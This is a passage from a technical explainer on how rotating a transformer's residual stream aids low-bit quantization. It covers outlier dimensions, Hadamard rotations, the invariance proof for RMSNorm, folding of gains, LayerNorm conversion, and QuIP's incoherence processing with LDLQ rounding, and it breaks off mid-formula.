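# Rotating a transformer's residual stream: how compression and quantization methods use it, and what it shows about basis alignment

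## Background: extreme values, rounding, and changes of coordinates

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and it passes its internal state from layer to layer as lists of numbers. Quantization shrinks the model by storing these numbers in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The lost precision does the most harm where a few numbers are far larger than the rest. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that deal with such extreme values by rotation. These methods multiply the internal state by a matrix that changes its coordinates, multiply the weights by a matching matrix so that the model still computes the same function, and only then round. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, reports that most competitive 4-bit research pipelines now begin with a rotation or a related linear change of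 coordinates, although the models that companies release use such steps unevenly. Rotation methods are also relevant to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, because they raise the question of whether a model depends on the particular coordinates in which its weights are stored.

### The residual stream and its outlier dimensions

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information from one token to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) blocks, which process each token separately. Both kinds of block read the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix,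 and write to it by adding their result through another weight matrix. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added.

All reading from and writing to the stream goes through matrices, so the design gives no coordinate a special role. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In their terms, the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that neither the architecture nor the training makes any set of coordinate directions special. One would then expect any large feature to spread over all d coordinates.

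Measurements contradicted this expectation. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, had values up to 20 times larger than those in the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values across the layers, all in six coordinates. Setting these coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600–1000%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

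Outlier dimensions have persisted in newer models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found fixed coordinates with persistently large values in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They distinguish these from massive activations, which are extremely large values on only a few tokens. When they tried capping the values by clipping the residual stream of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100 during training, training diverged. In the models that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) covers, the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the total variance on average, with a range from 1% to 17%, and the top five hold about 19%. If variance were spread equally across a stream of 4,096 coordinates, each would hold about 0.02%.

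*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) uses kurtosis to measure extreme values because it does not need a threshold for what counts as large. The paper treats the d coordinates of one token's vector as d samples from a single distribution. It divides the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean by the square of their variance, then averages the result over many tokens. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3, and heavier tails give higher values. If features lay in random directions relative to the coordinates, each token's coordinates would look like Gaussian samples and the kurtosis would be close to 3. In a 200-million-parameter model it was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors.

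The extreme values are therefore tied to individual coordinates of the basis in which the model is written, a tendency called basis alignment. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed it to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. They acknowledge that although a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since the features themselves could have Gaussian activations. The pattern also holds in larger models. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured a kurtosis above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and about 3 in every layer after a random rotation.

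### Rounding with a shared step

Quantization replaces each number with a small integer times a step size. A group of numbers shares one step, because storing a separate full-precision step for every number would save no memory. In symmetric quantization to N bits, the step is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so each number becomes an integer between −7 and 7. The simplest procedure, round-to-nearest, rounds each number independently to the nearest multiple of the step, so the error in each number is at most half a step.

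A rounding error of up to half a step can be large when the largest entry sets the step for the whole group. For example, the vector (16, 1, −1, 1) has a 4-bit step of 16/7, or about 2.29. The 16 becomes the integer 7 and is recovered exactly. The other three entries are each 0.44 of a step from zero, so they round to zero, and the squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With 8 bits, the divisor would be 127, the step 0.126 and the squared error about 0.0002. Jokar relates this kind of error to the crest factor, the ratio of the largest absolute value in a group to the group's root mean square. In a group of G entries, the crest factor is 1 when all entries have the same size and √G when only one is nonzero. For (16, 1, −1, 1) it is 1.99, close to the maximum of 2.

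Quantization methods can reduce the precision of three parts of a transformer, which the usual shorthand labels W, A and KV, in that order. W is the weights, and A is the activations, the vectors that enter each weight matrix while the model runs. KV is the attention cache, the keys and values that attention blocks keep from earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for all three, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Quantizing only the weights saves a lot of memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take at least 350 GB at 16 bits, but would take roughly 88 GB at 4. Quantizing the activations as well lets the chip multiply in low precision, which is faster.

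Weights are easier to round because they are fixed, so there is time to round them carefully. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the error. It measures that error by its effect on the layer's output for a small sample of text, called the calibration data. The method processed models of 175 billion parameters in about four GPU hours.

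Unlike weights, activations depend on the input, so the system has to quantize them while the model runs (*OneComp*, 2026). Their values are also much less even. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that the distribution of weights was flat and uniform, whereas the activation outliers in the models it examined were about 100 times larger than most other values. If all the activations share one quantization step, an ordinary coordinate then has only two or three usable levels, even at 8 bits.

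The outliers stay in the same coordinates from token to token, which suggests giving each coordinate its own step. Xiao and colleagues simulated this on OPT-66B, an open model from Meta that averaged 69.5% on four tasks at 16 bits. At 8 bits, average accuracy fell to 32.9% with one step per token but was 69.4% with one step per coordinate. However, fast matrix hardware cannot use per-coordinate steps. A matrix product sums terms x_j·w_j over the coordinates j, and a step that varies with j does not factor out of the sum. If all the x_j share a step, it does factor out, so the chip can add integers and rescale once at the end.

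Before rotations, researchers tried two ways around this obstacle. LLM.int8(), from Dettmers and colleagues, keeps the outliers in higher precision. It multiplies every coordinate that contains a value above 6 in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8. On a 13-billion-parameter model, 8-bit rounding with a single scale per matrix had raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 15.11 of a similarly rounded model a fifth of the size. LLM.int8() brought it back to 12.45. But the separate 16-bit path is hard to run efficiently, and only a minority of researchers kept using this approach. SmoothQuant, from Xiao and colleagues, instead shifts the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights. It divides activation coordinate j by a factor s_j and multiplies the corresponding weights by s_j, which leaves the product unchanged. The factor is s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α),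 and at the usual α = 0.5 the activations and weights for each coordinate end up with the same maximum. This worked well at 8 bits, on models of up to 530 billion parameters. At 4 bits it works much less well. In results reported by Liu and colleagues, SmoothQuant at W4A4KV4 is about 28 points less accurate than the unquantized LLaMA-2 7B.

### Rotations and the Hadamard matrix

LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant both leave each extreme value in its original coordinate, whereas a rotation mixes the coordinates. In this literature, "rotation" means any orthogonal matrix (a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I), including reflections. Multiplying vectors by Q preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the change.

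The rotations that these methods use most come from Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices with entries of +1 and −1 whose rows are mutually perpendicular. Dividing an n×n Hadamard matrix by √n gives a rotation in which all entries have the same size, so every input coordinate contributes equally, up to sign, to every output coordinate. A simple construction works when n is a power of two. It starts from the 1×1 matrix (1) and repeatedly doubles its size by placing four copies of the current matrix in a square and reversing the signs in the bottom right one. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) notes that a computer can apply a matrix built this way in about n·log₂n operations. For n = 4,096 this is about 49,000, compared with nearly 17 million for an arbitrary matrix.

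The 4×4 matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Dividing by √4 = 2 and multiplying by (16, 1, −1, 1) gives:

- first entry: (16 + 1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 8.5
- second entry: (16 − 1 − 1 − 1)/2 = 6.5
- third entry: (16 + 1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 8.5
- fourth entry: (16 − 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 8.5

The largest value is now 8.5, so the 4-bit step falls to 8.5/7, or about 1.21. Three entries round without error. The entry 6.5 equals about 5.35 steps, so it rounds to 5 steps and is reconstructed as 6.07.

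| Coordinates | Vector | Step | Stored integers | Recovered vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (16, 1, −1, 1) | 2.29 | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (16, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Rotated | (8.5, 6.5, 8.5, 8.5) | 1.21 | (7, 5, 7, 7) | (8.5, 6.07, 8.5, 8.5) | 0.18 |

The error is about 16 times smaller for the same number of bits. The rotation discards no information, and the vector's squared length is 259 before and after. The 16 is split into four parts of 8, and the small entries appear as differences added to those parts. Rotating the rounded vector back gives (15.79, 1.21, −1.21, 1.21), and the squared error is still 0.18 because rotations preserve length. The large entry is now slightly off, but the three small ones are still nonzero.

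No single rotation flattens every vector. The matrix in the example above is its own inverse, so it would turn the nearly flat vector (8.5, 6.5, 8.5, 8.5) into (16, 1, −1, 1), recreating the outlier it removed. The usual safeguard is the randomized Hadamard transform, which flips the sign of each coordinate at random before applying the Hadamard matrix. This makes an unlucky match between vector and matrix improbable. According to Jokar, a random rotation provably reduces the crest factor of a spiky vector from the order of √d to the order of √(log d).

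### Two questions

The success of rotations seems to conflict with the importance of the outlier dimensions. Zeroing half a dozen coordinates ruins a model's predictions, yet a rotation can spread their large values across thousands of coordinates of ordinary size without changing the output. This raises the question of what the success of rotations shows about basis alignment, and in particular whether a trained model relies on the coordinates it is stored in or whether they are only a by-product of training.

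The other question is why learned rotations beat random ones. Liu and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of LLaMA-2 7B to 4 bits under 100 random rotations. All 100 versions compute the same function before quantization, but afterward their average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best and worst. Random Hadamard matrices mostly did better, though their accuracy still varied by as much as 6 points, and an optimized rotation outperformed the best random rotation of either kind. Kurtosis does little to explain the spread, because a random rotation already lowers it to about 3.

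## Why a transformer can be rotated without changing its output

The blocks of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so a matching change in the weights can cancel a change of coordinates in the stream. Normalization complicates this because it rescales the stream vector before each block reads it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that under the normalization used in many current models, the cancellation is exact for every rotation, a property the paper calls computational invariance. Every method that merges a rotation of the stream into a model's weights depends on this property.

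### The theorem and its proof

Let x be one token's stream vector, written as a row of d numbers, so that matrices multiply it from the right. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other open models normalize x with RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The result is √d·x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The constant √d doesn't affect the argument, so let n(x) = x/‖x‖. RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which we assume for now is 1.

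Each block then replaces x with x + F(x), where

F(x) = σ(n(x)·W_in + b_in)·W_out + b_out.

W_in, the reader, stands for all the matrices through which the block takes input from the stream. These are the query, key and value matrices in an attention block, and the first layer in an MLP block, including the gate if there is one. W_out, the writer, produces what the block adds to the stream, and b_in and b_out are optional biases. The symbol σ stands for everything between W_in and W_out, whether attention or the MLP's nonlinearity. After the last block, the model normalizes x once more and multiplies it by the output head, W_head, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

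The theorem is that for any orthogonal d×d matrix Q, the following replacements leave the logits unchanged for every input:

| Part of the model | Role | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | starts the stream | E | EQ |
| Reader | stream to block | W_in | QᵀW_in |
| Reader's bias | stays inside the block | b_in | b_in |
| Writer | block to stream | W_out | W_outQ |
| Writer's bias | block to stream | b_out | b_outQ |
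| Output head | stream to logits | W_head | QᵀW_head |

The proof goes through the modified model step by step and shows that a token's stream vector is always xQ, where x is the vector at the same point in the original model.

1. The stream starts as a row of the embedding matrix. The same row of EQ is xQ.
2. A rotation preserves length, because ‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = ‖x‖². Normalization therefore gives n(xQ) = xQ/‖xQ‖ = xQ/‖x‖ = n(x)Q. In other words, RMSNorm commutes with Q.
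3. The modified reader computes n(x)Q·QᵀW_in = n(x)W_in, which is exactly what the original reader computes. The input to σ, and so its output, is the same in both models.
4. The modified writer and its bias multiply the block's original output by Q, giving F(x)Q.
5. The residual addition gives xQ + F(x)Q = (x + F(x))Q, so the stream is again the original vector times Q. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for every block.
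6. At the end, the head computes n(x)Q·QᵀW_head = n(x)W_head, the original logits.

The nonlinearity σ does not have to commute with Q because the reader cancels Q before σ is applied and the writer restores it afterward, as *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) points out. The paper also includes the small constant ε that implementations add under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Adding ε does not affect the result, since the divisor still depends on x only through its length.

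Rotating the stream does not change the queries, keys, values, attention weights, or the activations of the neurons inside the MLPs. Rotary position encodings need no adjustment because they act on the queries and keys. Position embeddings that the model adds to the stream do need to be adjusted. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on optimizers, restate the theorem for such a model and multiply the position embeddings by the same rotation as the token embeddings. Biases added to the stream also need adjusting, which is easy to overlook. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, added such biases to one layer of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and changed the stream's coordinates without changing the biases to match. Some logits moved by about 10.

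Rotation changes the stream and the entries of every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and a quantizer rounds these values. The original and rotated models give the same output only before rounding, because rounding acts on each coordinate separately and does not commute with the rotation Q. The inputs to the matrices that write to the stream don't change, so any extreme values in them remain. QuaRot adds further rotations inside the blocks for this reason.

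The proof doesn't depend on training, so the theorem holds for any weights. Gong and colleagues checked this by applying one shared random rotation to a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters, which left its next-token probabilities essentially unchanged. The invariance is therefore a property of the architecture and gives no information about what a model has learned. In particular, it does not explain why training concentrates large values in a few coordinates.

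### A two-dimensional example

In a two-coordinate example, the stream is the vector x = (3, 4), and a reader with one output has weights w = (1, 2). The length of x is 5, so n(x) = (0.6, 0.8), and the reader outputs 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2.

Now let Q be the rotation whose columns are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A vector's new first coordinate is 0.6 times its old first coordinate plus 0.8 times its old second, and its new second coordinate is −0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. So x becomes x′ = (5, 0) and w becomes w′ = (2.2, 0.4). Normalizing x′ gives (1, 0), and the output is 1·2.2 + 0·0.4 = 2.2, the same as before the rotation.

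This rotation puts all of x into one coordinate, the opposite of what quantization needs. The theorem still applies to it, because the output stays the same under every rotation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

### Why the matrix must be orthogonal

Without normalization, any invertible matrix S would leave the output unchanged, because multiplying the weights that write to the residual stream by S would cancel with multiplying the weights that read from it by S⁻¹. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) begins with this general case when analyzing which weights an attacker could recover. It then restricts S to orthogonal matrices for models with normalization layers, because the normalization map does not commute with a general S.

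With a general S, the reader receives n(xS)S⁻¹ = x/‖xS‖ instead of x/‖x‖, so its output is multiplied by ‖x‖/‖xS‖. Suppose that S doubles the first coordinate in the example and leaves the second unchanged. Then x becomes (6, 4), with length 7.21, and the compensated reader is (0.5, 2). The output is (6·0.5 + 4·2)/7.21, or about 1.53 instead of 2.2. A constant correction to the weights cannot fix this because the factor differs between tokens. It is 0.69 for (3, 4), 0.5 for (5, 0) and 1 for (0, 5). The factor is 1 for every x only if S preserves the length of every vector, and the square matrices that do this are exactly the orthogonal ones.

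Multiplying the whole stream by one positive constant also leaves the output unchanged (apart from the effect of ε), because normalization removes the constant. This does not help with rounding, since all the entries keep their relative sizes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a rectangular matrix can embed the stream in more coordinates without changing the model's function. Mapping the stream to fewer coordinates does not generally preserve the function, because a linear map of this kind must send some nonzero vectors to zero. SliceGPT's deletion of coordinates after the exact rotation is therefore an approximation.

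### Gains

A real RMSNorm layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It computes n(x)·diag(γ), where γ is the vector of gains and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix generally does not commute with a rotation. Let the gains in the example be (2, 1). In the original model, they scale (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8), and the reader's output is 1.2·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.8. After the rotation, the normalized vector is (1, 0). Applying the same gains gives (2, 0), and the output is 2·2.2 = 4.4. The output changes because the gain of 2 now scales a mixture of the two old coordinates instead of only the first.

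Moving the gains into the reader before rotating solves this problem. Since (n(x)·diag(γ))·W_in = n(x)·(diag(γ)·W_in), multiplying row i of the reader by γ_i and setting the gains to 1 leaves the output unchanged. In the example, the reader becomes (2·1, 1·2) = (2, 2), and its rotated version is (2.8, −0.4).

| Procedure | Vector entering the reader | Reader | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1.2, 0.8) | (1, 2) | 2.8 |
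| Rotation without folding | (2, 0) | (2.2, 0.4) | 4.4 |
| Folding only | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Folding, then rotation | (1, 0) | (2.8, −0.4) | 2.8 |

This step, which practitioners call folding or fusing the gains, is exact and adds no computation at run time. It has to include every matrix that the normalization layer feeds. The gains in front of an attention block go into the query, key and value matrices, those in front of an MLP go into its first layer and gate, and those of the final normalization go into the output head. Some models save memory by using one matrix for both the embedding and the head. Rotation alone preserves this sharing because it changes both copies in the same way, but folding puts the final gains only into the head, so the converted model has to store two matrices.

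Sweeney worked out which changes of coordinates are possible if the gains stay in place. The rotated layer would need new gains γ′ with Q·diag(γ′) = diag(γ)·Q. Entry by entry, this means Q_ij·γ′_j = γ_i·Q_ij, so γ′_j must equal γ_i wherever Q_ij is not zero. If all the original gains differ, each column of Q can have only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Q must therefore be a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and can flip their signs.

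Without folding, a rotation can mix two coordinates only if their gains are equal in every normalization layer of the model. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public checkpoints from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains, but no pair was tied across all layers. Signed permutations don't help quantization, because they only reorder the absolute values in a vector. An ordinary RMSNorm model therefore needs folding before a rotation can spread out an outlier. A model designed with one gain per layer for all coordinates would not need folding. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that RMSNorm with a single scalar gain commutes with every orthogonal matrix.

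Gains can be folded into a fixed weight matrix only if they stay constant while the model runs. Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, often use adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN), whose gains and shifts depend on the current step. Quantizers for these models therefore have to compute their transforms online, at every linear layer of every denoising step, according to *KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026).

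### LayerNorm and its conversion to RMSNorm

Older transformers such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector x's entries from each entry, rescales the result, applies gains γ and adds a learned offset β. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying x by the matrix M = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ, where 1 is the column of d ones, and it removes the part of x along the all-ones direction. After a rotation Q, LayerNorm still removes the all-ones direction of the new coordinates, which usually corresponds to a different direction in the original stream. Mean subtraction commutes with Q only if Q·11ᵀ = 11ᵀ·Q, which requires Q to map the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative, and a random rotation almost never does this.

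In the example without gains, LayerNorm first centers (3, 4) to (−0.5, 0.5). It then divides by the length, and the reader (1, 2) gives 0.71. Rotating first gives (5, 0), which LayerNorm centers to (2.5, −2.5). After LayerNorm divides this vector by its length, the rotated reader (2.2, 0.4) gives 1.27 instead.

Bouquet and colleagues rotated random vectors with 64 coordinates, normalized them, rotated them back and compared the results with normalizing the original vectors. The largest difference in any entry was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is floating-point error, 0.92 for LayerNorm and 4.2 for AdaLN. A typical entry after LayerNorm has a size of about 1.

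A small transformer with random weights is a poor guide to how much LayerNorm's mean subtraction matters in a trained model, because its gains are still at their starting values and it has not developed outlier dimensions. When Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in such a transformer, a shared rotation still changed its predictions very little. They suggest that ignoring the mean subtraction may be reasonable in practice, at least for designing optimizers. But when Sweeney flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates in the trained GPT-2, which would preserve the output under RMSNorm but not under LayerNorm, the logits changed by as much as 105.8. A gap of only 10 between two logits means odds of about 22,000 to 1. By comparison, permitted changes of coordinates moved the logits of seven trained models by at most 0.00013.

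Fortunately, LayerNorm can be rewritten exactly. Ashkboos and colleagues introduced the conversion in SliceGPT, and Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLF-Q*, spell it out for image models. It rests on the fact that in a model with LayerNorm in front of every reader, no reader ever receives the mean of the stream. Removing the mean earlier therefore loses nothing the model uses. The steps are:

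1. Multiply the embedding, every writer and every writer's bias by M. Everything that enters the stream then has mean zero, and because additions preserve this, the stream is always xM.
2. Replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has no gains. The mean is already gone, so only the rescaling remains.
3. Fold the gains into the reader, which becomes diag(γ)·W_in, and the offset into the reader's bias, which becomes b_in + β·W_in.

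The converted model computes the same function as the original and can be rotated by any Q, which makes the writers W_out·M·Q and the readers Qᵀ·diag(γ)·W_in. In the example, M turns x into (−0.5, 0.5), and the rotation turns that into (0.1, 0.7). Dividing by the length and taking the dot product with (2.2, 0.4) restores 0.71. Gong and colleagues describe the invariance as exact for LayerNorm once its gains are 1 or have moved into the adjacent weights, but the mean subtraction must move too. Sun and colleagues also multiply the position embeddings and the class token (an extra token that collects information for classification) by M. They convert the ViT and DeiT image models this way but leave LayerNorm in place in Swin models.

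### Where the normalization sits

Folding works only if a matrix directly follows the gains and nothing else uses their output. This holds in the "pre-norm" design, where each block normalizes its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalized. QuaRot explicitly assumes a pre-norm design.

Some models normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the update is x + n(F(x))·diag(γ). This placement generally breaks the invariance because of the gains γ. The normalization itself commutes with the rotation, since n(F(x)Q) = n(F(x))Q. The gains cannot be folded forward into a later weight matrix, because their output goes straight into the addition. They also cannot be folded backward into the writer, because the normalization lies between the two and its divisor would change. To keep the rotation, the model would have to replace diag(γ) with the full matrix Qᵀ·diag(γ)·Q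 and multiply by it at every step.

The original transformer design has a related problem because it normalizes after the addition, which makes the new stream n(x + F(x))·diag(γ). The next reader can absorb these gains for its own input, but the same vector also continues along the skip path, which bypasses the block, and the gains must be applied there too. SliceGPT's pseudocode also normalizes after the addition, but this doesn't affect the proof because the normalization there has no gains. In both designs, the invariance also holds if a layer's gains are all equal, since a multiple of the identity matrix commutes with every rotation.

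### Different rotations at different layers

The residual addition forces all layers to share one rotation. If the stream is rotated by Q₁ and a block's output by Q₂, their sum is xQ₁ + F(x)Q₂, which in general is not a rotated version of x + F(x). Gong and colleagues gave every weight matrix in their random transformer its own random rotation. The model's predictions shifted significantly, but much less than with arbitrary invertible matrices.

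A model can still use different rotations at different points if it converts the stream between them. Multiplying the skip path by Q₁ᵀQ₂ turns xQ₁ into xQ₂, so the addition works as before. However, the skip path has no weight matrix to absorb this product, so the model needs an extra d×d multiplication for every token wherever the rotation changes. SliceGPT needs these multiplications because it uses a separate rotation for each block, while QuaRot and SpinQuant avoid them by using one rotation for the whole stream.

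### The neurons inside an MLP

The theorem covers the residual stream but not the hidden layer of an MLP, which lies between its two matrices. There, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate, or neuron, separately. ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the hidden vector (3, −4) into (3, 0). Under the rotation from the example above, (3, −4) becomes (−1.4, −4.8). Both entries are now negative, so ReLU returns (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the 3.

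Some changes of coordinates inside an MLP leave its output unchanged. Reordering the neurons has no effect if the rows and columns of the surrounding matrices are reordered to match. *GradMetaNet* (2025) also lists a scaling symmetry for ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the next matrix can divide it out. Neither change mixes neurons with each other. A method can still rotate the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the MLP's output matrix, as QuaRot does, but it has to compute the first rotation at run time because the nonlinearity prevents that rotation from being merged into the MLP's first matrix.

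The architecture fixes the coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer, so a general rotation there changes the function. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the only parameters tied to individual coordinates are the gains, and folding removes them without changing the function. The nonlinearity is therefore an obvious possible cause of large values concentrated in a few neurons, but there is no such obvious cause for large values concentrated in a few stream coordinates.

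## QuIP and QuIP#: random rotations that make weights easier to round

*QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) brought random rotations into language-model quantization. It rotated each weight matrix separately, a step it called incoherence processing, then rounded the matrix and undid the rotation every time the model used it. It therefore did not need computational invariance, which lets a single rotation pass through a whole network. *QuIP* left the activations at 16 bits and aimed for 2 bits per weight, where each weight can take only four values.

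### The error measure and the matrix H

Take a weight matrix W with m rows (one per output) and n columns (one per input). In this section the input x is a column vector, so the layer computes Wx. If Ŵ is the rounded matrix, the average squared error in the layer's output over the calibration data is

E‖(Ŵ−W)x‖² = tr((Ŵ−W)H(Ŵ−W)ᵀ), where H = E[xxᵀ].

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. GPTQ minimizes the same quantity. Because this quantity is computed separately for each layer, it is only a proxy for the damage to the model's predictions.

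H describes the layer's inputs. Its diagonal entry H_jj is the mean square of input j, so an outlier dimension appears as a very large diagonal entry. The off-diagonal entry H_ij is the average product of inputs i and j, and is large when the two tend to move together. The eigenvectors of H are the directions in which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue is the mean square of the inputs along its direction. A weight error of a given size does more harm along a direction with a larger eigenvalue.

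Suppose a layer has two inputs with H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The eigenvalues are 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). Rounding the weights (0.4, 0.3) to the nearest integers gives (0, 0), with an error of (−0.4, −0.3) and a loss of 0.466. Rounding them to (0, 1) gives a larger error, (−0.4, 0.7), but a loss of only 0.146, because the two inputs are usually similar and errors of opposite sign mostly cancel in the output.

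Real layers have many directions in which rounding errors have little effect on the layer's output. In OPT-2.7B, Chee and colleagues found that, on average across layers, only about 2% of the eigenvalues of H exceeded 1% of the largest one.

### Incoherence

A matrix is incoherent if none of its entries is large relative to the average. QuIP applies this idea to both W and H, with a parameter μ:

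- W is μ-incoherent if |W_ij| ≤ μ‖W‖_F/√(mn) for every entry. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the smallest possible μ is the crest factor of the whole matrix.
- H is μ-incoherent if it has a set of unit-length eigenvectors whose entries are all at most μ/√n in absolute value.

For H, μ lies between 1 and √n. It reaches √n when an eigenvector points along one coordinate axis, as happens when one input varies independently of all the others. A smaller μ means the matrix is more incoherent. Some later papers use "incoherence" in the opposite sense. QuaRot, for example, describes a matrix with "high incoherence" as hard to quantize, meaning a matrix with a large μ.

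QuIP makes both matrices incoherent by drawing two random rotations, U of size m×m and V of size n×n, and replacing W with UWVᵀ and H with VHVᵀ. The error measure stays the same. If Δ is an error in the original weights, the corresponding error in the rotated weights is UΔVᵀ, and it costs

tr(UΔVᵀ · VHVᵀ · VΔᵀUᵀ) = tr(UΔHΔᵀUᵀ) = tr(ΔHΔᵀ).

The first step uses VᵀV = I. The second holds because U rotates the output error without changing its length. A good rounding of the rotated matrix is therefore an equally good approximation of the original. The rotation does change which matrices rounding can produce, because the grid now lines up with the rotated coordinates.

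At run time, the model computes Uᵀ(Ŵ_rot(Vx)), where Ŵ_rot is the rounded version of UWVᵀ. The input and output are both in their original coordinates, so the method does not require RMSNorm, folded gains or a rotation shared between layers. It works without conversion on the OPT models, which use LayerNorm. The residual stream keeps its outlier dimensions. QuaRot later merged most rotations into the weights, which rotates the activations as well. QuIP's success shows only that the entries of individual matrices are too uneven for a shared grid. Because QuIP undoes each rotation immediately, its success is not evidence about whether a network depends on the coordinates of its residual stream.

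### LDLQ rounding

Like GPTQ, QuIP rounds W column by column and corrects later columns for earlier errors. The rule for column k is

Ŵ_k = round(W_k + (W_1:k−1 − Ŵ_1:k−1)·a_k),

where W_1:k−1 is the block of columns already rounded and a_k is a vector that determines how much of each earlier error to carry over.

QuIP chooses these vectors using the LDL decomposition H = LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal and L has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the vectors a_k, padded with zeros, and let η be the error that the rounding operation itself makes at each step. The rule implies Ŵ − W = η(A+I)⁻¹, so the total error is tr(η(A+I)⁻¹·LDLᵀ·(A+I)⁻ᵀηᵀ). Setting A = L − I cancels L and leaves tr(ηDηᵀ). The method is called LDLQ after this decomposition.

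In the two-input example, D has diagonal entries 0.19 and 1, and the carry-over factor is 0.9. LDLQ rounds 0.4 to 0, adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second weight, and rounds the resulting 0.66 to 1. The result is (0, 1), which has the smaller output error of the two roundings above.

If the weights are spread evenly between the integers, each rounding error has a mean square of 1/12. The average error is then (m/12)·tr(D) for LDLQ and (m/12)·tr(H) for plain rounding to the nearest integer. In the example, tr(D) is 1.19 and tr(H) is 2. Chee and colleagues proved that no other carry-over rule computed from H alone has a lower average or worst-case error.

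QuIP also proves that LDLQ is equivalent to GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues had derived differently. The analysis of LDLQ therefore also applies to GPTQ. On a random 1000×1000 matrix, the two implementations gave identical outputs. LDLQ takes less computation because it needs one matrix factorization, whereas GPTQ's implementation needs two and a matrix inversion.

The optimality proof assumes that weights can round to any integer. A b-bit grid has only 2^b levels, so a correction can push a weight past the end of the grid, and the algorithm then has to clip it. QuIP constructs a case in which clipping makes LDLQ worse than nearest rounding, but reports no such problem in real models.

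### Why incoherence helps

The advantage of LDLQ depends on how much smaller tr(D) is than tr(H). For a μ-incoherent H, Chee and colleagues proved that

tr(D) ≤ (μ²/n)·tr(H^½)²,

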